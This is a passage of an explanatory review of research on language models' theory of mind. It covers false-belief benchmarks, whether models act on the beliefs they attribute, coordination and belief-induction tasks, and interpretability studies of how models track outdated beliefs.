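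Belief tracking consists mostly of working out who learned of what, and here the program does that. The paper counts the lists as part of the state of the world, which is defensible because Kailey's absence from the room is a fact about the world. Belief tracking and state tracking may also not be fully separate inside a model. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) found that models handle false beliefs partly with general machinery for noticing that a description differs from the current state of things. But if the lists count as part of the state of the world, "state tracking" includes most of what a false-belief task was designed to test, so the conclusion that benchmarks mainly test state tracking is much weaker than it sounds.

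*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* warns that the gains may reflect how well the stories fit its rules rather than a general improvement in theory of mind.

Help that raises a model's score also doesn't reliably show where the model is weak. Shi and colleagues built LIMP, a system that helps with a different step. It has GPT-4o estimate how likely a person's words and actions would be if a possible explanation were true, such as that Mary wants to hinder John. LIMP scored 76.6% on MuMA-ToM, but only 55.3% without this step. If PDDL-MIND's gain is evidence that models are bad at state tracking, LIMP's gain is equally good evidence that they are bad at reasoning about motives. Both may be true, or enough help with one step may let a model make up for weakness in another.

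### Right about the world, wrong about the belief

A cleaner test would use the same story to check both a model's record of the world and its answer about a belief. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, using 50 scenarios adapted from HI-TOM. In each, a person sees an object in one place. The object then moves to one of two other places, and the person either sees the move or misses it, which gives four versions of each scenario. For each version, the researchers asked where the object was and where the person thought it was.

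Given a complete record of the events, GPT-4o always located the object correctly but got only 57% of the belief questions right. It answered all four belief questions correctly in 6% of the scenarios. It had trouble connecting the events to what the person knew. It wasn't simply reporting the object's location, since it often made mistakes even when the person had seen the move and that location was the right answer.

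Liao and colleagues then tested their own system, PIP-ToM, which uses GPT-4o and keeps a separate store of what each person has seen, done or heard. The table shows accuracy with and without these stores.

| | Where is the object? | Belief, person saw the move | Belief, person missed the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-ToM without separate stores | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| PIP-ToM | 100% | 98% | 99% |

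The version without the stores made 78 errors on moves the person had missed, and each time it answered with the object's real location. This is expected, because that version uses the whole record as evidence of what the person believes. The 22% is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4o by itself. But the experiment shows how much a per-person record can add when the state of the world is already known. PDDL-MIND's "seen" and "heard" lists are such a record.

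The same experiment on PDDL-MIND would give the model the state of the world after each action but withhold the lists. The paper's conclusion would be much stronger if the model's scores stayed high, while a drop would mean that the lists accounted for much of its original performance.

The answer probably varies with the benchmark. The state of the world is easy to follow in Liao and colleagues' scenarios, but GPT-4o seemed to lose track of events in ExploreToM's longer stories. MuMA-ToM's questions about helping and hindering seem to depend on neither kind of record. PIP-ToM scored about 84% on them with or without its separate stores, but 68% without the component that works out what each piece of evidence can show about a person's motives.

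Newer models have also changed which questions are hard. Liao and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, which several OpenAI models have since overtaken, scored 98.0% on MMToM-QA's belief questions with no outside help, but 49.7% on the goal questions, the same as guessing.

### Scoring the beliefs a model writes down

Another way to locate an error is to ask for more than the final answer. *DEL-ToM* (2025) argues that a correct answer may be a guess, and has the model write out each belief update so the steps can be checked. The OmniToM benchmark, by Bawatneh and colleagues, goes further by asking models to list every character's beliefs and scoring the whole list.

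Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score on these lists, 61.6 out of 100, but answered 80.7% of the ordinary multiple-choice questions about the same stories correctly. Its list score was 78.5 for facts about the world and 52.9 for characters' beliefs about the world, and the other eight models showed the same pattern. Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that models can recover the facts of a story but have trouble working out which facts each character knows.

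A second task supports this. The researchers gave models the finished list and asked them to label each entry. The best model was 97% accurate at labeling how deeply nested a belief was, but no model got above 75% on whether a belief was private, shared by some characters or known to all.

A list can reveal an error that the final answers don't show. In one story, Xiao Gang and Zhang Wei find a shirt in a box on a terrace. Zhang Wei leaves, and Xiao Gang moves the shirt to a drawer. Llama-3.3 70B answered all six questions correctly, including that Xiao Gang expects Zhang Wei to look in the box. But it also listed Xiao Gang as believing that Zhang Wei knows about the move. If Xiao Gang believed that, he would expect Zhang Wei to look in the drawer.

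The gap between facts and beliefs is still hard to measure precisely. A model can copy most facts from the story, but it has to choose which of many possible beliefs to list, and the reference lists reflect Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices. Scores also depend heavily on the judge. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama-3.3 70B, which agreed less often with human judges, scores rose by 14 to 19 points. Replacing Claude's reference lists with another model's raised scores by 2 to 7 points and put Gemma-3 27B ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

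Writing good lists also seems to be partly a separate skill from answering the questions. Gemma came second of nine models on the original lists but last on the multiple-choice questions, with 54%. Bawatneh and colleagues asked for the lists and the answers separately, so a list does not show which beliefs the model relied on when it answered. Llama, for example, may have listed the wrong belief about Zhang Wei without using it to answer.

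## Do models act on the beliefs they attribute?

Someone who realises that Sally still thinks her marble is in the basket will expect her to look there, and won't call her foolish for doing so. A language model that correctly answers the question about Sally's belief won't necessarily use that answer when it predicts or judges what she does.

### One story, three questions

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, test this with 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday situations. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

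- **Awareness:** Is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No.)
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- **Judgement:** Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so the model being tested has to infer, for example, that Mary can't see into a closed can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept a story only if none of three crowdworkers found a fault in it.

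The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the 21 models. Guessing would score 50.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

In at least 46% of the stories (95.6 − 49.5), GPT-4o answered that the person was unaware of the problem but then predicted what an informed person would do. GPT-5 did this in at least 34%. Guessing can't explain the low judgement scores either, because most models usually called Mary's purchase unreasonable, as if she had known about the mould.

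GPT-5, the newest model in the comparison (August 2025), did worse on behaviour and judgement than o1-preview, which is 11 months older. All of these models are now old, so the scores don't show how large the gap is in the best models of late 2026.

Gu and colleagues also collected one human answer to each question about 50 of the stories, and people's accuracy dropped much less than the models' from awareness to judgement. They tried several wordings of the judgement question, such as asking whether it was wrong of Mary to pay. The three models they tested never scored above 30% on any of them, so the wording doesn't seem to be the main problem.

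### What reminders change

Gu and colleagues then gave some of the models help. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Help | GPT-4o, behaviour | GPT-4o, judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 15.3 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| Instruction to think step by step | 62.8 | 39.2 | 77.2 | 39.4 |
| Reminder of the model's own answer about awareness | 82.8 | 42.2 | 96.9 | 84.1 |
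| Instruction to think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 77.8 |
| Reminder and awareness instruction together | 93.5 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 96.5 |

Reasoning alone often didn't help, because the model didn't consider what the character knew. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. Thinking step by step, GPT-4o concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control "given that the toolbox contains a dangerous snake". When instructed to consider awareness, it noted that the neighbour doesn't know about the snake.

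It seems that these models could work out what people know and use that information, but often didn't consider it unless something in the prompt pointed to it.

However, *SimpleToM* has no true-belief controls, so a model that treats everyone as ignorant would get every question right. Some models seem to lean this way on the awareness question. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 91.8% on it, while a version three times as large scored 62.1%. If a model answers "no" out of habit, its wrong prediction about Mary comes from failing to attribute the belief to her, rather than from failing to use it.

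The reminders have the same problem, since they could push a model towards answering as if people were unaware. Testing them on a matched story in which Mary looks inside the can before going to the cashier would show whether they improve reasoning or only shift the answers.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, make a broader criticism. They distinguish two abilities:

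- **Literal theory of mind** is the ability to predict what others will do. It includes inferring the beliefs, desires and emotions behind their behaviour.
- **Functional theory of mind** is the ability to adapt to a particular partner by responding rationally to how that partner behaves.

By these definitions, all three *SimpleToM* questions test literal theory of mind, because the model never has to interact with Mary. Riemer and colleagues argue that most benchmarks have this limitation and are therefore "broken". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference a "knowing-doing gap".

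Their main example is a game of Rock, Paper, Scissors in which the partner plays the same move for 100 rounds. If the partner always plays Rock, the model should soon play Paper every time. Riemer and colleagues measured how often the model correctly predicted the partner's move, and how many points its own moves cost it compared with the best reply. This cost is called regret, and the average per round is

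R = (1/T) × Σ(r*ₜ − rₜ)

where T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the model's score in round t and r*ₜ is the score from the best reply. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, a player who chooses at random has a regret of about 1. The researchers also calculated what the regret would have been if the model had always played the best reply to its own prediction.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had followed them | Actual regret |
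|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 nearly always predicted the partner's move and still played little better than chance. The program in the last row, which learns from a table of moves and results, did far better.

A model can also act better than its predictions would lead it to. When Mixtral had to write out its reasoning, its predictions were right only 33.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Its regret was 0.65, but following those predictions would have given a regret of about 1.00. According to the published abstract, neither ability implies the other.

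No opponent can exploit a model that mixes its moves evenly, but Riemer and colleagues argue that this strategy guards against the worst possible opponent and misses easy wins against the actual one. They also tested models on a cooperative game and on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The gap also appeared in the cooperative game, where models should have done well if their only problem was a preference for being nice to their partner.

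### Is the gap about theory of mind?

A further experiment makes the results harder to interpret. Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B which move its partner was about to make. The model's regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors was still 0.24, or 0.15 when the prompt stressed maximising its score, compared with 0.08 for the simple program. Choosing a reply to a known move doesn't require theory of mind, so something other than a failure of theory of mind must have caused these losses.

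Long prompts seem to be part of the explanation. When the prompt included the partner's move and the instruction to maximise, removing the payoff table lowered regret from 0.15 to 0.10. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing the history of earlier rounds lowered it from 0.77 to 0.21. Riemer and colleagues also think the model had trouble reasoning over so much text.

The predictions are also weak evidence of theory of mind. After 50 rounds of Rock, a model can predict another Rock by continuing the pattern, without attributing a mind to the partner. The experiment therefore shows that a model may not act on a correct prediction, but it reveals little about beliefs.

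### Are most benchmarks broken?

Riemer and colleagues argue that psychologists can test people with questions because people apply the same understanding when they act. Language models don't reliably do this, so a high score on a question-and-answer test can mislead anyone deciding whether to let a model act on its own.

The argument is right about that decision, but it relies on too sharp a contrast between models and people. Gu and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Ian Apperly, who distinguishes inferring someone's perspective from using it. Adults often made mistakes in a task that required them to allow for another person being unable to see certain objects. Question-and-answer tests can also detect some inconsistency, as FANToM's "All" score does.

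"Broken" is also too strong a word for a test that measures belief attribution well. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind is enough when a person wants only insight from a model and makes the decision themselves. But they argue that people increasingly want models to act, and that even an adviser should be able to recommend an action. This is a good reason to add tests of action, but it doesn't make the existing questions worthless.

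Tests of how a model acts don't show what is going on inside it, either. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) defines functional theory of mind as behaviour consistent with having and using models of other agents' minds, whatever the mechanism. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the simple learning program meets this definition, although it only records moves and results. A functional test avoids the problem of models not using what they know, but it is as open to shortcuts as a false-belief story.

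The experiments also used open models that were already behind the best ones in 2025, including Llama 2 and 3, Mixtral and Mistral Large 2. Newer tests have adopted the distinction. *DialToM* (2026), for example, separates questions about mental states in a conversation from forecasts of where the conversation will go.

### Testing for a single model of the mind

When different questions depend on the same belief, consistent answers are evidence that one underlying model of the person produced them. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test the computation behind a language model's answers rather than just its behaviour. The paper treats theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. This causal model should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically (coherence), apply in different settings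 (abstraction), and give matching results whether it is used to predict an action or explain it (consistency).

In their first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside them, but he has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open in all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. They compared its answers with those of several rule-based models.

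GPT-4o agreed best with the full model of human reasoning, in which Jason crosses the room only if he believes the box holds nothing he likes. It therefore passed the test of coherence, but the test is easy because the full model predicts "box" in 85% of cases.

To test abstractness, Muchovej and colleagues replaced the containers with two films at a festival, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. The genres, action and romance, correspond to the fruits, so every combination in one setting has a counterpart in the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that GPT-4o's answers in one setting perfectly predicted its answers in the other.

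| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between settings |
|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 |
| The beliefs | 0.78 |
| The desires | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well.

The consistency test checks whether GPT-4o's inferences about mental states match its predictions of actions. Suppose that, given that Jason walks to the basket, GPT-4o infers that he likes oranges and thinks the box holds only apples. If the researchers add those mental states to the original question, GPT-4o should predict that Jason goes to the basket. A stricter version uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each mental state should be from GPT-4o's action predictions, then compares the result with its direct answers. GPT-4o was inconsistent on both versions in both settings.

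Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks an abstract and consistent theory of mind. The consistency results support this better than the comparison between settings does, because the two settings are less equivalent than they look. A sensible person might be willing to walk 50 steps but not to wait an extra 85 minutes. Muchovej and colleagues suggest that the change from effort to time explains why GPT-4o matched the human model less well with films. Some actions also reveal little about desires. If Jason opens the nearby box believing it holds both fruits, he could like either one.

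The researchers expected scores near the maximum, but they didn't give the same tests to people, who may not be perfectly consistent either.

Muchovej and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They ran the May 2024 version in November 2024. They expect other models to perform similarly, but call this an open question. They also took GPT-4o's answers from the probabilities it gave to the next word, so the results don't show how a model that reasons before answering would perform.

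### Coordinating through shared knowledge

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, have two copies of a model play a word game. Each copy has a profession, and both see the same four words in random order. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. With a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on who knows what:

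| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | stitches | It relates to both jobs |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can't aim for a tailoring word, so the tailor should adapt |
| Neither player | bicycle | Neither can rely on the other recognising a word linked to their own job |

The prompt tells both players which of these situations they are in. Each of the 14 models played 90 games, one for each combination of ten pairs of professions, the three situations and three kinds of prompt.

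Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game where at least one player knew the other's profession. Most other models did so in about 20–30% of games when one player knew. The informed player usually made the mistake, choosing the word for their own job or the shared word. When neither player knew, most models scored 10–30% if prompted to think about the other player's knowledge. Without that instruction, they almost always failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled.

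The experiment has no non-social control. The closest is the version where both players know, because a model can find "stitches" just by looking for a word that relates to both professions. Most models failed to agree on the expected word in more than half of these games. Their failures in the harder versions may therefore come partly from trouble with word associations or with the aim of the game. Asking a single model which word best fits both professions would help separate these causes.

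Rocca and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro look for errors in the models' written reasoning. When only one player knew, the most common errors were about the other player's knowledge, such as assuming that the surgeon knew about the tailor. In many lost games, the reasoning tracked both players' knowledge correctly. The researchers interpret this as a failure to act on knowledge, but a player can reason perfectly and still lose because the other player chose badly.

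The expected word is also debatable when neither player knows the other's job. "Bicycle" stands out as unrelated to the rest, but "stitches" also stands out because it is related to two of them. Two players who both chose "stitches" would win the game, but the main score would not count this as the expected result. Without a human comparison, it is unclear which word people would choose.

The claim that only frontier models succeed rests mainly on one model, since most of the others were open models with at most 31 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage in guessing which words belong together. Two of the ten scenarios are nearly identical: both involve a tailor, a surgeon and the word "stitches" or "stitch".

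### Giving someone a false belief

In Sally-Anne tests, a model has to say what someone believes after certain events. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses this by having the model make someone hold a specified belief. For example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room, when it is actually in reception. The model can move people and objects but can't talk to anyone. One solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception.

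The 600 tasks combine up to three such goals and include beliefs about other people's beliefs. As a control, each task has a matched question-and-answer version that involves the same beliefs but doesn't require the model to act. The model reads a story in which the goals are achieved and has to answer every question about the result correctly.

The percentages below follow from the paper's counts and comparisons between participants.

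| | True-belief tasks, acting | False-belief tasks, acting | False-belief tasks, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly but achieved only a third of the false-belief goals. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but often succeeded at only one of them on a given task. It achieved the goals but failed the questions in 74 cases, and did the reverse in 62. This supports Riemer and colleagues' point that we can't infer what a model can do from its answers, including when it answers worse than it acts.

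GPT-5 clearly beat the 40 human participants, who were recruited online, on false-belief tasks. After passing two practice tasks, the participants used a drag-and-drop display and had one attempt at each task. People who influence others' beliefs as part of their job might do much better.

Slater and colleagues also report that the models' success varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a hospital. They suggest that models may rely more on word associations than people do. The evidence for this is weak in GPT-5's case, because with 88 false-belief tasks in each setting, chance alone would produce about as much variation as they found.

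### What else does success require?

Achieving a false-belief goal also requires planning. The model has to act in the right order, avoid undoing an earlier step and satisfy every goal at once. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, each additional goal cut the odds of success on false-belief tasks by more than half.

Planning isn't the only obstacle, since the two Haiku models could operate the environment well enough to achieve most true-belief goals but achieved almost no false-belief ones. True-belief goals may be easy, though, because a model can often achieve them by leaving people and objects together. The newer Claude models and Gemini answered questions about false beliefs well but did much worse when they had to act, so their problem is more likely to be planning or using the environment.

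Every model also did better on the parts of a task that involved no beliefs, such as getting the laptop to reception. These parts provide a useful non-social comparison, but they are often simpler to arrange. A better control would involve no beliefs but require equally long plans, such as getting several objects into different rooms when some can't be moved until others have been.

*EnactToM* (2026) shows how much these other demands can affect a score. Its agents have to decide when to communicate, whom to inform and how to work through partners with limited abilities. All seven frontier models scored 0% on its hard tasks, while their average score on questions about beliefs was 45%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks were scored by Pass^3, a strict measure of reproducible success over repeated runs. On single-run averages, Gemini-Pro scored 63.3% on the questions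 and 6.7% on the tasks. The gap is still very large, but a model could fail a task because it communicated or planned poorly, as well as because it didn't act on a belief it had attributed.

A model can also create a false belief by following a recipe in which it lets someone see the object, sends them away, and then moves it. This is the Sally-Anne template in reverse, and it might be enough for the simpler goals. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts could explain their results. Goals about what one person thinks another believes are harder to achieve with such a recipe, but the newer models did about as well on those as on goals about simple beliefs.

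The same version of GPT-5 took both this test and *SimpleToM*. In most cases it could make Olivia believe something false about a laptop, but it often predicted that shoppers like Mary would act on facts they didn't know. One likely reason is that the goals in Slater and colleagues' test state which beliefs matter, whereas the question about whether Mary will pay doesn't mention what she knows. An agent trying to keep Olivia's birthday present a surprise would have to notice for itself that her beliefs matter, and then take them into account in its plans.

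## How do models solve false-belief tasks internally?

A model's answers and actions do not directly show how it arrived at them. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can inspect the numbers it computes while reading a story and change some of them to see whether its answer changes. These experiments suggest that models handle a character's outdated belief much as they handle an outdated photograph.

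### Attention heads and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates this list in a series of steps called layers. After the last layer, it uses the final token's activations to predict the next token.

Each layer contains attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, when the model has to predict where Sally will look, one head may put most of its attention weight on the word "basket" and copy information about it to the end of the text. The open model Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers of 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads.

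### Decoding a belief does not show that the model uses it

Researchers decode information from a model's activations by training a simple classifier to predict a fact about the story from the activations alone. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) did this with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and stories from BigToM. In the story about Noor, a coworker swaps her oat milk for almond milk. Zhu and colleagues added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". For each attention head, they trained one classifier to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

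Many attention heads contained information about whether the statement was true. Most contained none about Noor's belief, but the classifier was right about her belief over 80% of the time for a group of heads in the middle layers. No single word is enough to determine whether Noor believes the statement, because that depends both on which milk the statement names and on whether she saw the swap.

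But a model can contain information without using it, so Zhu and colleagues shifted the heads' activations in the directions their classifiers had found and checked whether the model's answers changed. The table shows accuracy in percent for Mistral and for DeepSeek-7B, another small model. "Both" means the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story correctly.

| Push towards | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
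|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| A random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| "Noor believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| "Noor believes this, but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The direction for Noor's belief had hardly more effect than a random one, even though a classifier could identify her belief from it. The combined direction had a large effect on both models. Mistral got many more pairs right, while DeepSeek did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, so the intervention mostly made DeepSeek more inclined to treat people as mistaken.

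*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* gives a clearer example of the gap between decoding and use. The models were given a story in which Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. A classifier given the activations at a colour word could tell with 100% accuracy whether the colour was the one Anna believed or the real one. But the part of the activations that controls which colour the model names did not separate the two. Replacing that part with the same part from another story changed answers about the real colour nearly as much as answers about Anna's belief.

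### Causal patching

Causal patching tests more directly whether a model uses the information it encodes. A researcher runs a model on two stories, copies one component's output from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. The new answer can also show what kind of information the component carried.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, patched Llama-3-70B as it processed short stories set in a restaurant. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes is in her container, the model answers "coffee". In a matching story, Carla goes first and fills hers with tea, so the answer is "tea".

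The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so by then those activations contained the drink itself. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is correct for neither question. The copied activations must have encoded something like "the drink mentioned first", which is tea in one story and beer in the other. At that stage, the model had identified which drink to retrieve but hadn't yet retrieved it.

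Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback, and their experiments support the following steps:

1. As the model reads, it tags each character, container and drink by its order of appearance.
2. It stores the character's and container's tags alongside the drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model matches their tags to the stored ones and finds the drink's tag.
4. It uses the drink's tag to look back at the right place in the story and retrieve the word.

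Some stories also say whether Bob can observe Carla. If he can't, the correct answer about his belief is "unknown". Replacing the activations for that part of the story with those from a version where he can observe her changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink Carla used. The model seems to encode who can see whom and later use this to add Carla's actions to what Bob knows.

Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in two other models, one with 405 billion parameters, and when they used stories from BigToM. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so the mechanism explains the model's successes better than its failures. In the restaurant stories, a character who can't see the other lacks a belief about what the other did, rather than holding a false one, so these stories are a weaker test of false belief than the Sally-Anne task.

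### The false-photograph control

Looking up a stored item is useful for many tasks, so a lookback need not have anything to do with minds. Psychologists faced a similar question about children. Deborah Zaitchik's 1990 false-photograph task copies the structure of a false-belief task but leaves out the belief. Someone photographs an object, the object moves, and the child has to say where the photograph shows it. A child who fails both tasks may have trouble with any record that conflicts with the present. The problem is more likely to be with beliefs if the child fails only the false-belief task.

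*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that typically developing children find the false-belief and photograph tasks about equally hard. Autistic children, and deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign, reliably pass the photograph task but struggle with the false-belief task, though the children in those groups were at least two years older than the typically developing children.

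The photograph task doesn't perfectly match the false-belief task. Arora, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, point out that an old photograph isn't false, because it correctly shows where the object used to be. They describe a closer match, in which an ice-cream seller's sign points to the lake after the van has gone to the town hall. Like a false belief, the sign is wrong about where the van is now.

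### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, used the photograph control on Qwen2.5-14B and added a version in Python, a programming language. One set of prompts is about a taco truck that Bob moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane:

| | The record is out of date | The record is up to date |
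|---|---|---|
| Belief: where would Alice look for the truck? | She drives away before Bob moves it: Elm Avenue | She watches Bob move it, then drives away: Juniper Lane |
| Photograph: where does it show the truck? | Someone takes it before the move: Elm Avenue | Someone takes it after the move: Juniper Lane |
| Python: what is in list b after an item in list a changes? | `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list: the old item | `b = a` gives the same list another name: the new item |

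The correct answer differs between the two columns too, so comparing them isn't enough to find the heads that detect an outdated belief. The researchers also built pairs of stories with the same answer. In one story, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice seeing. In the other, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. She would look on Elm Avenue in both.

Suppose a head signals that Alice's belief is out of date. Copying its output from a story where she misses the move into one where she watches it should push the model towards Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in the second story. Like "beer" in the restaurant stories, Juniper Lane isn't the right answer in either story, so the head can't have caused the change by passing on the first story's answer.

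Sahin and colleagues measured the push in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If m is the logit of the alternative answer minus that of the correct answer, a head's score is

s = m(after patching) − m(before patching)

Each additional logit multiplies the odds of the alternative answer, relative to the correct one, by about 2.7.

The heads with the largest effects were in layers 29 to 35. To find the heads that retrieve the answer, the researchers used pairs in which the answer changed but Alice's belief was out of date in both stories, or in neither. These heads were mostly later, in layers 36 to 46. When both the answer and whether Alice's belief was out of date changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects (correlation 0.98). Google's Gemma-2-27B showed the same pattern. The models seem to first compute whether Alice's belief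 is out of date, then retrieve the old or new location.

### Shared heads and transferable signals

The attention heads that detected an outdated record were largely the same for beliefs, photographs and code. Sahin and colleagues scored all 1,920 heads on each kind of prompt, and the scores had a correlation of 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. A few dozen heads largely determine these correlations, because most heads had no reliable effect.

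A stronger test is whether the signal from one kind of prompt works in another. The researchers took 22 heads that detect outdated beliefs and calculated how their outputs differed, on average, between outdated and up-to-date records. They then added this difference to the heads' outputs on other prompts. (Researchers also add signals to activations to test whether models can notice changes to their own internal states.)

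On belief prompts, the signal from photographs moved the model's preference towards the wrong answer by 23.2 logits, the signal from beliefs by 20.9, and the signal from code by 15.6. These figures exclude the effect of a random change of the same size. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the prompts' own signal.

| Signal taken from | On belief prompts | On photograph prompts | On Python prompts |
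|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python | 75% | 23% | 100% |

The signals transferred well to belief prompts and less well to the other two kinds. If belief had the most specialised mechanism of the three, we would expect the opposite.

However, a large shift in logits doesn't necessarily change the answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the "out of date" signal from the model's activations after layer 41. On false-belief stories, this shifted the model's preference by an average of 13.5 logits towards the wrong location, but accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, compared with 94.7% for a random change. The right answer presumably had such a large lead that the shift rarely reversed it. Adding the signal on true-belief stories had a larger effect. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 64.4%, compared with 85.8% for a random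 change.

The same changes redirected the heads that retrieve the answer. On false-belief stories, these heads normally gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. Removing the signal made them attend more to the current location. To measure how much of the shift in preference came through these heads, the researchers restored the part of the heads' computation that determines where they attend. This undid 21% of the shift on false-belief stories and 58% on true-belief ones, compared with 5% and 7% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The signal therefore works partly by directing these heads' attention, but it must also influence the answer in other ways.

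### Is the signal about outdated records or about word order?

In all of Sahin and colleagues' belief and photograph stories, the old location comes first in the text. An attention head that signals "this record is out of date" would therefore look the same as one that signals "answer the first location". That shortcut also gives the right answer on the standard Sally-Anne story.

The Python prompts help separate the effect of copying the list from the effect of the relevant item's position, because the researchers could move the item by adding unrelated text. The outputs of the heads that detect outdated records depended much more on whether the program copied the list than on where the item was. When Sahin and colleagues patched pairs of programs in which the correct answer was at the same position, the effects were still 89% to 99% as large as without this matching.

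This rules out a signal for a fixed position, but the old value still appears before the new one in every program, so the heads could be signalling "the earlier of the two values". In another set of programs, the question is sometimes about an item that never changed, so there is only one value to report. The heads' outputs still differed depending on whether the list was a copy, which counts against this explanation. But the outputs also clearly varied with position, and this analysis shows only what the outputs contain, not how the model uses them.

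In a better test, Sally would see the marble's first move but miss its second, so that the answer would be neither the first location nor the last. Sahin and colleagues also want tests with at least three possible answers, because with only two it is hard to distinguish a signal that points to a particular place from a general bias towards one of them.

### Do other studies find parts that are specific to belief?

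*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* also finds that models store the values separately from selecting whose version of events to report. In the story about Anna's cup, one signal selects the colour she thinks the cup is, and another selects its real colour. Removing the belief signal from OLMo-2-7B lowered its accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to 0%, and removing the reality signal lowered its accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2.2%.

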